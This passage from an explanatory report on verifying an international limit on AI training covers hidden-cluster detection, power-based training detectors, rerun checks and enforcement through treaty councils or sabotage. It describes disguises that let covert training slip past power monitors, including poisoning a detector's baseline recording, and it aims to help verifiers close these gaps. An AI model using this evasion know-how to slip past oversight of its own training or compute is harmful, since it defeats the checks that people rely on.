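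The key is the weak point, because anyone who extracted it could make a chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips could withstand a determined government. They cite a 2024 estimate that robust on-chip security would take two to five years to develop, and by late 2025 they knew of no significant progress. Owners could also decline to install the reporting software. Until robust security mechanisms exist, location checks of this kind would work mainly against private owners.

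### The task that fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break the agreement must be under control. They divide the work into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from misuse, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They compared eight earlier proposals and found that these mainly addressed the first task.

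The first two tasks get more expensive as the computation needed for a dangerous model falls, but they remain possible. Inspectors already know where the monitored chips are and can have them switched off as a last resort, and new chips still have to come from a known factory. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because buildings that hold small clusters are hard to tell from ordinary ones. If governments fully controlled new production, they would have to search only once, when the agreement began, but anything they missed then could stay hidden.

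Their figures on chip ownership come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's approximately 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

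Knowing who owns a chip does not establish where it is. The facilities Epoch has identified hold only about 3 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 15%. Epoch looked for large, visible sites using public sources, so a government with access to company records should do much better.

Still, missing chips matter even if they are a small share of the total. If the million missing chips were all as fast as an H100, they would be enough for a thousand clusters of 1,000, each able to reach the draft's 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about a month. The AI Futures Project's plan sets a target of tracking 98.5% of chips at audited sites, but the remaining 1.5% of today's 20.2 million would be about 300,000 chips. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. They are right for a limit as low as theirs, because a cheater needs only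 enough chips for one forbidden run.

### Cooling and electricity

A data centre turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, and its cooling equipment distinguishes it from other buildings. The table shows how these signs become less noticeable at smaller sites. The times are based on the H100 speed assumed earlier and are given for both the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues and Aguirre's higher one.

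| H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling equipment | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Large cooling plants | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | About 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 9.5 months | About 800 years |

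A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs a building of only about 2,000 square metres, and a row of cooling towers beside a building that small looks odd from above. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or hotel. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with the kind of air conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

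Electricity records show the same decline. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously, and the United States alone has at least 137 large mining sites. A 100 kW data centre is one of millions of medium-sized customers. Investigators also need the electricity company's cooperation to see the records, and a cheating government could block it.

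Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may fail below that size. The evidence for the cut-off is slight. It comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, but the sample included only four smaller ones, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the result rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

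A search also has to avoid false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 200,000 buildings of roughly the right size and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of them as data centres. Inspectors would have to rule out 2,000 buildings, even if the classifier never missed a real data centre.

Open-source researchers also have trouble finding larger sites, though they can estimate the capacity of a site they know of. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* uses satellite images, regulatory filings and a model that infers power from cooling equipment to estimate that Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, holds 199,000 H100-equivalents and has 237 MW of power for its computers. But Epoch warns in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that its search may miss many sites under 100 MW, which could together hold a significant amount of computing capacity. It also says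 that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who is using it.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to hide. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judge that a state would be unlikely to hide a data center on the seabed rather than on land, mainly because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs, but they do not put the risk at zero.

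How serious these gaps are depends largely on how high the training limit is. Under Aguirre's limit, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to complete a forbidden run, so satellites could miss smaller sites without much harm. Under the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a site with 1,000 H100s would need a month. The lower limit leaves a larger safety margin if inspectors can enforce it, but they would have to find sites that satellites would probably miss. Both limits would have to fall as training methods improved, so over time the higher one would also require inspectors to find smaller sites.

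Uranium enrichment is easier to confirm than secret training because it leaves telltale particles. Biological weapons work is harder to control than AI training because germs multiply, while making more AI chips requires an advanced factory.

### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have got around the rules. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s had probably been smuggled into China by late 2025. They cite no source for this estimate, and its upper end is ten times its lower end, so readers can conclude little from it except that the trade is large.

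Criminal cases give smaller but firmer numbers. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced a case against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips. Scher and colleagues use a 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100. At that price, $160 million would buy roughly 5,000 H100s, which could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days.

The Chinese government now has little reason to help enforce American rules, but the draft treaty would require it to help find smuggled chips in China. Police could pose as buyers and sellers and watch the repair trade. If the government itself wanted a secret cluster, however, smuggled chips would suit it well because they would not appear in ordinary sales records.

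### Records and witnesses

To find small clusters, investigators would have to rely on documents and people. Manufacturers such as NVIDIA and Huawei, and the firms that build their chips into servers, know whom they sold to. Inspectors could compare their sales records with the national registers, much as nuclear inspectors compare a plant's books with its stock. If the records showed that a country had bought 1,000,000 chips and its register listed 940,000, the government would have to explain the other 60,000. Scher and colleagues expect that even secret government programmes bought most of their chips through channels that left a record.

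Baker and colleagues point out that a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips, so the suppliers' documents could reveal a site even if its owner had hidden the chip purchases. They also suggest checking new data centres for hidden rooms.

Satellite images or a gap in the records may identify a suspicious building, but inspectors have to go inside to be sure. Once inside, they can usually tell, because racks of servers and their cooling are hard to mistake for anything else. A government could still refuse them entry. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop their own ways of monitoring AI computing, which would not depend on that government's permission.

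People who work on a secret project may also report it. Building and running a data centre takes technicians, suppliers and researchers, some of whom may believe the project is dangerous. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful to foreign governments for finding clusters of 16 or more chips, but give satellites no role in finding clusters of fewer than 1,000. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, including a group of methods for uncovering covert projects.

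But smaller sites employ fewer people who could report them, and witnesses may come forward late. Pasechnik exposed Biopreparat about sixteen years after its founding. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could finish a forbidden run in a month. To prevent the run, investigators would have to find the chips while the owner was still collecting them or building the site.

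## Checking what declared chips are used for

Inspectors can use a register of chips to locate a data centre's hardware, but not to find out what it is computing. The same chips can be used to answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon. An owner who obeys the limit has to convince inspectors from a rival country that it is complying, without showing them its models, data or customers' messages, because inspectors who could see these could also copy them. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off between verification and secrecy in older arms control.

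At a site they know about, inspectors have to check that the chips did the work their owner declared and nothing else. They can check for undeclared work by adding up chip-hours, a method Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit Scher and colleagues propose, takes about 690,000 chip-hours, or just under 1% of the total. An owner who can account for 98% of its chips' time has therefore not shown that it kept to the limit. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is much easier to check this way, because a forbidden run would occupy the whole site for more than nine months.

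Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Five thousand H100s running for 90 days would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, sixteen times the lower limit. They warn that smaller uses could go undetected because they fall within the power sensors' margin of error.

### How training differs from ordinary use

When a model answers a question, which engineers call inference, the chips run data through it and its parameters stay the same. In training, the chips also work backwards to find how each parameter contributed to the error, then update the parameters.

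The extra work shows up in network traffic, memory and power use. Chips that train together exchange huge amounts of data to combine their corrections, whereas a group of chips doing inference can serve its own customers and send out little more than text. The parameters in memory keep changing during training and share the space with the corrections, but they stay fixed during inference. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a training cycle of about one second in which chips draw a lot of power to compute, then less while they communicate. Inference has no such regular cycle, because customers' requests arrive at irregular times.

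These differences are narrowing as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and an update makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Writing the attempts is inference. Suppose it takes 90% of the computation. Then only the remaining 10% looks like training, and the developer can do that part on other chips. Inspectors would have to notice that the parameters on the "inference" chips change from time to time, or that the attempts go to a training program and not to customers. Scher and Thiergart concentrated on the initial training of large models but expected that agreements might later have to cover inference and post-training.

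### Shavit's protocol

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) gave the first full design for checking training. Software built into each chip would briefly freeze it at random moments, about once every ten days in his example, and copy the part of the model in the chip's memory. The owner would keep the copy, and inspectors would need only its hash, a short code calculated from the copy that would change if anyone altered it.

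The owner would also keep a record of every training run, including the settings, the training data in order, and full copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors would pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the owner would have to produce the training record that led to it. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the inspectors would rerun only a few segments between consecutive saved copies and check that the resulting parameters nearly matched the saved ones. A genuine record would also show how much computation the run took.

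To protect the owner's secrets, the reruns would take place on a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides have checked, with no outside connection. The owner would first hand over only hashes of its records and bring the data into the cluster later. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspectors supply and guard the chips, while the owner controls the room around them and limits what leaves it, ideally to a result such as "pass" or "fail".

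Random sampling keeps the number of inspections manageable. Suppose an owner misuses 1% of its 100,000 chips. By the formula that nuclear inspectors use, checking 300 chips finds at least one of the misused ones with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

This assumes that every misused chip contains evidence. With one copy every ten days on average, about 5% of the misused chips would have none after a month, which lowers the probability of detection only to 94%. Using fewer chips for longer doesn't help the cheater much. If it used 100 chips for ten months, inspectors who checked 300 chips a month would make 3,000 checks and again have a 95% chance of finding a misused chip.

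But a copy from early in a run doesn't prove a violation, because the owner could still have stopped below the limit. Shavit therefore promises to detect only runs that reach twice the limit. To catch smaller violations, inspectors have to set their own target at half the limit, or lower if they want to stop a run before it finishes.

Shavit estimated that finding a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere among 10 million chips, within 30 days and with 90% probability, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would require about ten times as many inspectors. The world also now has roughly twice as many chips as he assumed.

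The protocol also depends on assumptions that Shavit could not guarantee. Inspectors must know about every chip. Tampering must leave visible damage, because he accepted that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security. The chip's software must be able to find the model in memory and to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Shavit knew of no reliable way to do this, so some chips would be exempt at first.

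The hardest requirement to meet is that nobody can easily fake a training record. Researchers had already fooled earlier versions of the rerun test, and Shavit left the search for a provably secure version to others. He suggested making owners commit to their training data before they start, so that they could not make up a record afterwards. This is difficult in reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of the data during training.

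### Six layers and their costs

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and in 2025 proposed six largely independent "layers" of verification, each of which should be able to detect violations without the others. The three technical layers are security features inside AI chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure things such as power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Scher and Thiergart add limits on the speed of connections between chips and emphasise that on-site inspectors can often make up for missing technology.

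A 2025 Oxford report by Harack and colleagues covers much of the same material. It proposes "digital perimeters" that record hashes of a cluster's traffic. Its other measures include on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and cryptographic proofs, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals.

| Method | What it can show | Whom or what both sides must trust | Main cost | Readiness in late 2026 |
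|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security inside the chip | Which code, data and model each chip ran | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Replacing insecure chips | Early versions on sale, probably too weak against a state |
| Network taps | What data passed between chips or left the building | A simple device that both can examine | New hardware and storage | Detailed designs |
| Power sensors with reruns | Whether declared work explains how hard the chips worked | The sensors and a trusted cluster | Sensors and the cluster | Tests on single chips and in simulation |
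| Slow connections | That groups of chips cannot easily train together | People who check the cabling | Some lawful work becomes impractical | Probably needs only minor changes to existing equipment |
| Resident inspectors | That nobody moves chips, cables or sensors | The inspectors | Staff and the risk of spying | Possible at once |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations that staff know about | The witnesses | Low, apart from protecting witnesses | Possible soon, reliability unknown |
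| National intelligence | Whatever an agency can discover | Each state's own agency | Agents and surveillance | Available, but other states cannot easily check the findings |

### Security inside the chip

A chip with "secure boot" starts only with approved system software. That software could make the chip sign a certificate stating which code and data produced each model. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets an inspector test a model without seeing it and without the owner seeing the test. Together, the two features could give inspectors the most complete view of what a chip did.

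They would also require rivals to trust whoever designed and made the chip. An American inspector might suspect a hidden switch in a Huawei chip, and a Chinese inspector one in an NVIDIA chip. Baker and colleagues note that existing security features have a mixed record at best. A graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and for 2024 Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities across its own and AMD's technologies of this kind.

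Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw in a finished chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and 4 million is only a fifth of the frontier AI chips that Epoch has counted. The UK's AI Security Institute has used Confidential Computing in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit, to run confidential safety tests on a model. But the participants wanted the test to work, so the pilot is little evidence of how well the technology would resist a government trying to break it.

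A compromise is to put a separate secure processor next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that could destroy the chip if anyone opened it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

### Taps on the network

A tap at the edge of a data centre could record everything that enters or leaves it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for one that would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspectors. The owner would have to keep the original data and present the matching part to a secure facility if the inspectors later challenged a hash. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance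 of exposing at least one.

The device would not need a processor that both sides trust. An optical splitter would give the owner a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the owner could check that only hashes were leaving. To prevent hidden messages, the device would also rewrite the parts of each data packet that could carry one and change the packets' timing. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

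A tap at the edge of the building cannot directly detect secret training inside it. The tap makes the resulting model hard to get out, but by then the owner has already broken a ban on training. Taps between the chips could detect the training, though they would have to handle far more data.

### Power measurements

In 2026, researchers tested several ways to recognise training from electrical measurements. The cheapest uses readings that the chips already produce. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine built-in counters once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, without measurably slowing the chips. Their method was about 98% accurate across nine types of chip, but it detected only 43% of training that used the most effective disguise. The chips' owner also controls the software that reads the counters, and could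 replay old readings while the chips did something else.

A probe outside the chip avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped one around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200, the H100's successor. They recorded 17 language models in training, language models in use, and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and told these three categories apart with 97% accuracy. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's parameters.

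They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. A detector that had never seen the disguise it was tested on still caught three of them at least 99% of the time. The fourth slipped small updates of a few parameters into long stretches of inference, and detection fell to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. Adding a test for the power dip raised detection to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

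Detectors like these have to be trained on examples of cheating. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained one only on permitted work and had it flag everything else. On one H200 running a small model, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would set off more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for many chips raising the alarm together, as would happen in a large training run.

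Kimpson also found an easy way to sabotage the detector. Inspectors have to record permitted work on the owner's chips and set the alarm level from that recording. Adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of permitted work raised the alarm level so much that the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training. The sabotage caused no extra false alarms to warn the inspectors, and the detector still caught undisguised training, so a simple test would not have exposed the fault. Inspectors would therefore need to control what the chips run during the recording.

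A single meter on the building's power supply would be easier to install and guard than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated such a meter for a data centre where either training or inference used most of the power. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute observations, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Of the eight disguises they tried, only extreme changes in the amount of work per step defeated it. The strongest version of this disguise hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute observations, but over a whole day the meter still caught at least 87% of the runs.

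In small experiments, training with that disguise also needed about two to four times as much computation to reach the same result. But other work with a regular rhythm can also trigger the alarm, and the figures for the meter come from simulated power data. None of the four studies tested its method on a large training run in a working data centre.

### Rerunning the work

Even a perfect power meter cannot show that the declared work took place. An owner could declare ten hours of inference and use the same power for ten hours of something else. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) treats this as a separate problem, which inspectors have to solve by rerunning the work or obtaining a mathematical proof that it was done.

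Reruns can be hard to check because chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. Badash, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hawkeye* that small differences can build up until an honest rerun no longer matches the original. If inspectors accept approximate matches, an owner can use the leeway to hide messages in a model's answers or to run undeclared work alongside the declared work.

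In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that most of this apparent randomness in inference has known causes. If the owner records the type of chip, the software versions and how many requests the chip handled together, a rerun gives the same result down to the last bit. Only the number of requests changes constantly, and recording it adds almost no overhead. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduced the arithmetic of several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor, so inspectors may not need the same hardware.

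Results still varied for a few programs that let parts of a calculation finish in random order. The experiments also covered only inference. A long training run on thousands of chips has many more points where a repeat could diverge from the original, so inspectors may have to keep accepting approximate matches for training.

### Why cryptographic proof is still too expensive

A zero-knowledge proof would let an owner show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data or the model. The owner turns the calculation into a very large set of equations and produces a short proof that they all hold. The inspector can check the proof quickly, without trusting the owner's chips or repeating the work.

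Producing the proof takes far longer than the calculation. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented Kaizen, a system for proving that someone trained a neural network correctly. Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove one training step, using 16 images, for an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. A graphics chip can do such a step in well under a second, so the proof takes at least a thousand times as long. At that ratio, proving a 30-day run would take more than 80 years on equally fast equipment, and the largest language models have tens of thousands of times as many parameters as that network.

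In 2023, Shavit ruled out such proofs for large training runs because they took too much computation. Cankaya reports significant progress since then in proofs for language models, though these too need calculations that give exactly the same result every time. Even a proof that took little computation would cover only the run the owner declared, so inspectors would still have to show that this run left no time on the chips for an undeclared one.

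### Slow connections and resident inspectors

Inspectors could make large training runs impractical by limiting the connections between chips, instead of working out what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Suppose a group sends text to 5,000 users at a total of 1 megabyte a second. One full set of corrections for a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 200 gigabytes. Sending it over a connection just fast enough for the text would take more than two days, and training needs many thousands of such exchanges. Developers can compress the corrections and exchange them less often, so the limit would have to be low enough to keep large training runs impractical even as these methods improve.

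Whether slow connections between groups of chips work depends on the limit on training. Without any outside connection, a group of 128 H100s would take about 600 years to reach Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, but only seven and a half months to reach the limit of 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues propose. Slow connections would therefore enforce the higher limit well, but they would enforce the lower one only if the groups were much smaller or inspectors also watched what each group did.

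Someone also has to make sure that the owner doesn't secretly add a faster cable. Resident inspectors could do this, much as American inspectors watched the gate of the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. They could count chips, guard the meters and trace the cables without waiting for new technology. But they couldn't see what a chip was calculating, and the owner might suspect them of stealing secrets. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that most of the technical methods needed years of research, so an agreement reached soon would depend heavily on inspectors.

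### Switching chips off

If inspectors cannot identify what a chip is being used for, the draft by Scher and colleagues falls back on switching it off. A chip without power cannot train anything, so inspectors need only confirm that it is off, which is much easier than confirming what a running chip is computing. Koopmanschap and Barten add that the operator can cut the power to an entire data centre from a single point, and that inspectors can keep checking that it stays off.

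The owner would lose the use of equipment that may have cost billions of dollars, and its customers would lose the service. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore see better monitoring as a way to keep permitted work going, which would make governments more willing to join an agreement.

Switching chips off also leaves them ready for use. A large site could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP within hours of the power coming back. To lengthen this breakout time, inspectors could have the owner remove the network cables or store parts of the servers at another site, so that restarting the data centre would take weeks.

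## Enforcing an AI training ban without a court

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, member governments and an Executive Council, rather than a court, would decide whether someone had broken the ban and would act to stop the training run. If an intelligence agency learned of a hidden cluster of chips, or inspectors found work at a data centre that its owner could not explain, governments would question one another, and the Council would rule on what they could not settle. Any member could act alone if it thought the danger was great enough.

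### Complaints and rulings

Under Article XI, a member that suspects another of cheating sends a complaint to that member's government, the Council and the head of the technical body. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues chose a shorter deadline because software can spread quickly, and they think even five days may be too long.

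If the accuser is not satisfied with the explanation, it can ask the Council to investigate. The Council can have the technical body collect documents, hold closed technical meetings or approve a challenge inspection. If it approves an inspection, the accused government would have 24 hours to open the site. Until then, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. But the accused government must approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

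If the Council finds a violation, it can impose closer monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which include sabotage and military attack. The draft sets no deadline for the Council's ruling.

### Whether the accused can block a finding

MIRI's summary of the draft describes the Council as a possible "neutral arbitrator". The Council's first members would be the United States and China, the two governments most able to carry out a forbidden training run. Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions of the Council but does not define "proactive". The word probably distinguishes the Council's own decisions from its members' vetoes over the technical body. If so, a finding of violation or an order to surrender chips would need consensus. No article requires an accused member to abstain, so either government could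 block a finding against itself.

The draft gives no voting rule for findings other than consensus. One could argue that findings don't need consensus, because Article III says that without it "the proposed changes are not adopted", and a finding applies the rules without changing them. But even then, an accused member could block a challenge inspection. Scher and colleagues suggest that the Council could pass its recommendations on to the UN, but both governments have a veto in the Security Council too.

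The Council would work much better against countries other than the United States and China. If those two governments both believed that a company in a third country was training a forbidden model, they could rule against that country at once, and no other member could stop them.

A different voting rule would not solve the problem while the Council has two members. Requiring consensus would let the accused government block any penalty, while automatic penalties, like snapback in the 2015 Iran deal, would let the accuser win every time. The head of the technical body could cast a deciding vote, but neither government is likely to let an official order it to hand over its chips. Acheson and Lilienthal had a similar objection to the Baruch Plan.

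### Acting without a ruling

Article XII lets a member take protective actions on its own, before any ruling, if it has "credible evidence" that someone inside or outside the agreement is developing superintelligence in breach of the limits, or is about to. Except in emergencies, the member should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. After that it may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It must announce what it is attacking and on what conditions it will stop, and it may not use the action to take territory or change a government. The other members promise not to retaliate against a measured action.

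The Council reviews each action afterwards and can penalise one that was unnecessary or disproportionate. If that decision also needs consensus, a Council member could block a ruling against its own attack, much as the United States vetoed enforcement of the judgment Nicaragua won against it. The United States and China would each be judging the other's conduct as well as their own.

The legal basis is also weak. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Members might be taken to have consented in advance, but countries outside the agreement have not. The Kellogg-Briand Pact had the same weakness, because each government decided for itself whether its war was defensive.

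Scher and colleagues argue that states would use force against such a threat with or without a treaty, and that writing the rules down strengthens deterrence and makes abuse harder. This is plausible for a small country with one illegal site, but much less so for an American missile strike on a Chinese data centre, or the reverse. The target would deny the charge and call the attack unprovoked, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Bombing could also leave inspectors knowing less than before, as it did in Iran.

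### How far a violator gets in five days

Suppose a government starts a forbidden run on 10,000 H100s. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they perform about 3.5 × 10²³ a day. The table assumes that another member complains as soon as the run begins, which is the best case for enforcement.

| Time since the start | Stage | Computation completed |
|---|---|---|
| 36 hours | Accused must acknowledge the complaint | 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
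| 2.9 days | Run reaches the draft's limit | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 5 days | Explanation due | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 6 days | Earliest deadline for opening the site, if the Council approves an inspection at once | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 4 years | Run reaches 500 times the limit | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The government would exceed the limit two days before its explanation was due, so the complaints procedure cannot prevent a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, but it may not need to. Suppose a dangerous model takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly as much as the largest known runs of 2025. The same chips would need about four years to train it, and other governments would have nearly all of that time to investigate, impose sanctions and cut off the power. A low limit therefore gives them early warning. If the limit were 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nobody could prove a violation until the dangerous model was finished.

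More chips and better training methods both shorten the warning time. A hundred thousand H100s would reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in under five months, and a million in about two weeks. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, a violator with 10,000 chips would finish soonest by waiting 16 months and then training for 11, a total of two and a quarter years instead of four.

Enforcement therefore has to rest on control of the chips. Once a training run is finished, the model's owner can copy it onto ordinary storage drives, and seizing the data centre will not bring the copies back. Before then, other governments can limit how many chips a violator can run and for how long. Scher and colleagues considered going further and dismantling the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild enough for a breakout. They decided to keep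 the chips because the chips have lawful uses and because they think inspectors can track them.

### Leaving the agreement

A member may withdraw on the same grounds as in the nuclear and chemical treaties, but it must give 12 months' notice instead of about three. During that year it must either place its larger clusters and chip-making equipment under Council-approved control or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it can still be subject to protective actions.

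These terms would close the route North Korea took out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They would work against a country with a few thousand chips and powerful neighbours. But a great power that wanted to leave so it could train would be very unlikely to give up its chips first. With a million H100s, it could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP within the first month of notice, so the notice period protects the other members only if they can already stop the chips from running.

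### Denying chips and cloud access

Under the draft agreement, members would withhold AI chips and the machines that make them from countries outside it. They would also need authorisation to sell those countries any other chip made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, which has been in use since about 2011. Outsiders could still rent AI chips inside member countries, where monitors would check the work. Scher and colleagues add that members could end these rentals too, and even block access to finished AI models.

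This is outcasting, and it suits AI better than most technologies because so few companies make the chips. During the Cold War, Western governments ran a similar embargo against communist countries that covered semiconductors among other goods. Each supplying government can also block sales without waiting for the Council.

An embargo on chips works slowly because the violator keeps the chips it already has. It could not stop a three-day training run, but it might disrupt a four-year one, since AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years and the violator would need replacements. Cutting off cloud access works faster, but a customer renting monitored chips was probably not using them for forbidden training.

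Denial is also weakest against the countries that matter most. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, but the United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so it has little more to withhold. It could offer to lift some of those restrictions if China joined the ban, which would give China something to lose by cheating.

### Switches and licences

Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either government permanently shut down the other's chips. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. Or countries could put their most important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner broke the agreement.

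*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) argues that governments may want to build the capacity for a coordinated halt before they need it. On-site inspectors could report unapproved training runs. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares hiding such a run from them to taking off from a runway without air-traffic control noticing.

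A licence has to expire quickly to enforce a low limit. If chips need a new licence every 30 days, a violator with 10,000 H100s can complete up to 10²⁵ FLOP after its last renewal, ten times the draft's limit of 10²⁴. To keep the violator below that limit, the licence would have to last less than three days, or less than seven hours if the violator had 100,000 H100s. But if only a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is dangerous, a 30-day licence would stop 100,000 H100s at about a fifth of that amount.

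A government that can shut down a rival's data centres can also use that power as a weapon, since hospitals, banks and armies may depend on them. In a crisis over Taiwan, the United States and China might each be tempted to switch off the other's chips first. A third country could use the same power for blackmail, and hackers might steal it. The chips' owner would also try to bypass the shutdown mechanism, and current chips probably could not withstand a determined state's attempts. Placing data centres abroad avoids that technical problem because the host can cut the power, but neither the United States nor China is likely to let another country control its military computing.

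### Deterrence by sabotage

Another proposal starts without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (a technology executive) predicted that great powers would sabotage any rival close to superintelligence. As Delaney summarises their reasoning in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, each power would fear for its survival if a rival built superintelligence alone, so it would attack the rival's data centres or their energy supply. Expecting such an attack, no government would try to build superintelligence alone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy.

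*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes sabotage that escalates from cyberattacks to secretly corrupting a model, and then to destroying data centres or chip factories. Stability would require each side to see what the other was doing and be able to stop it.

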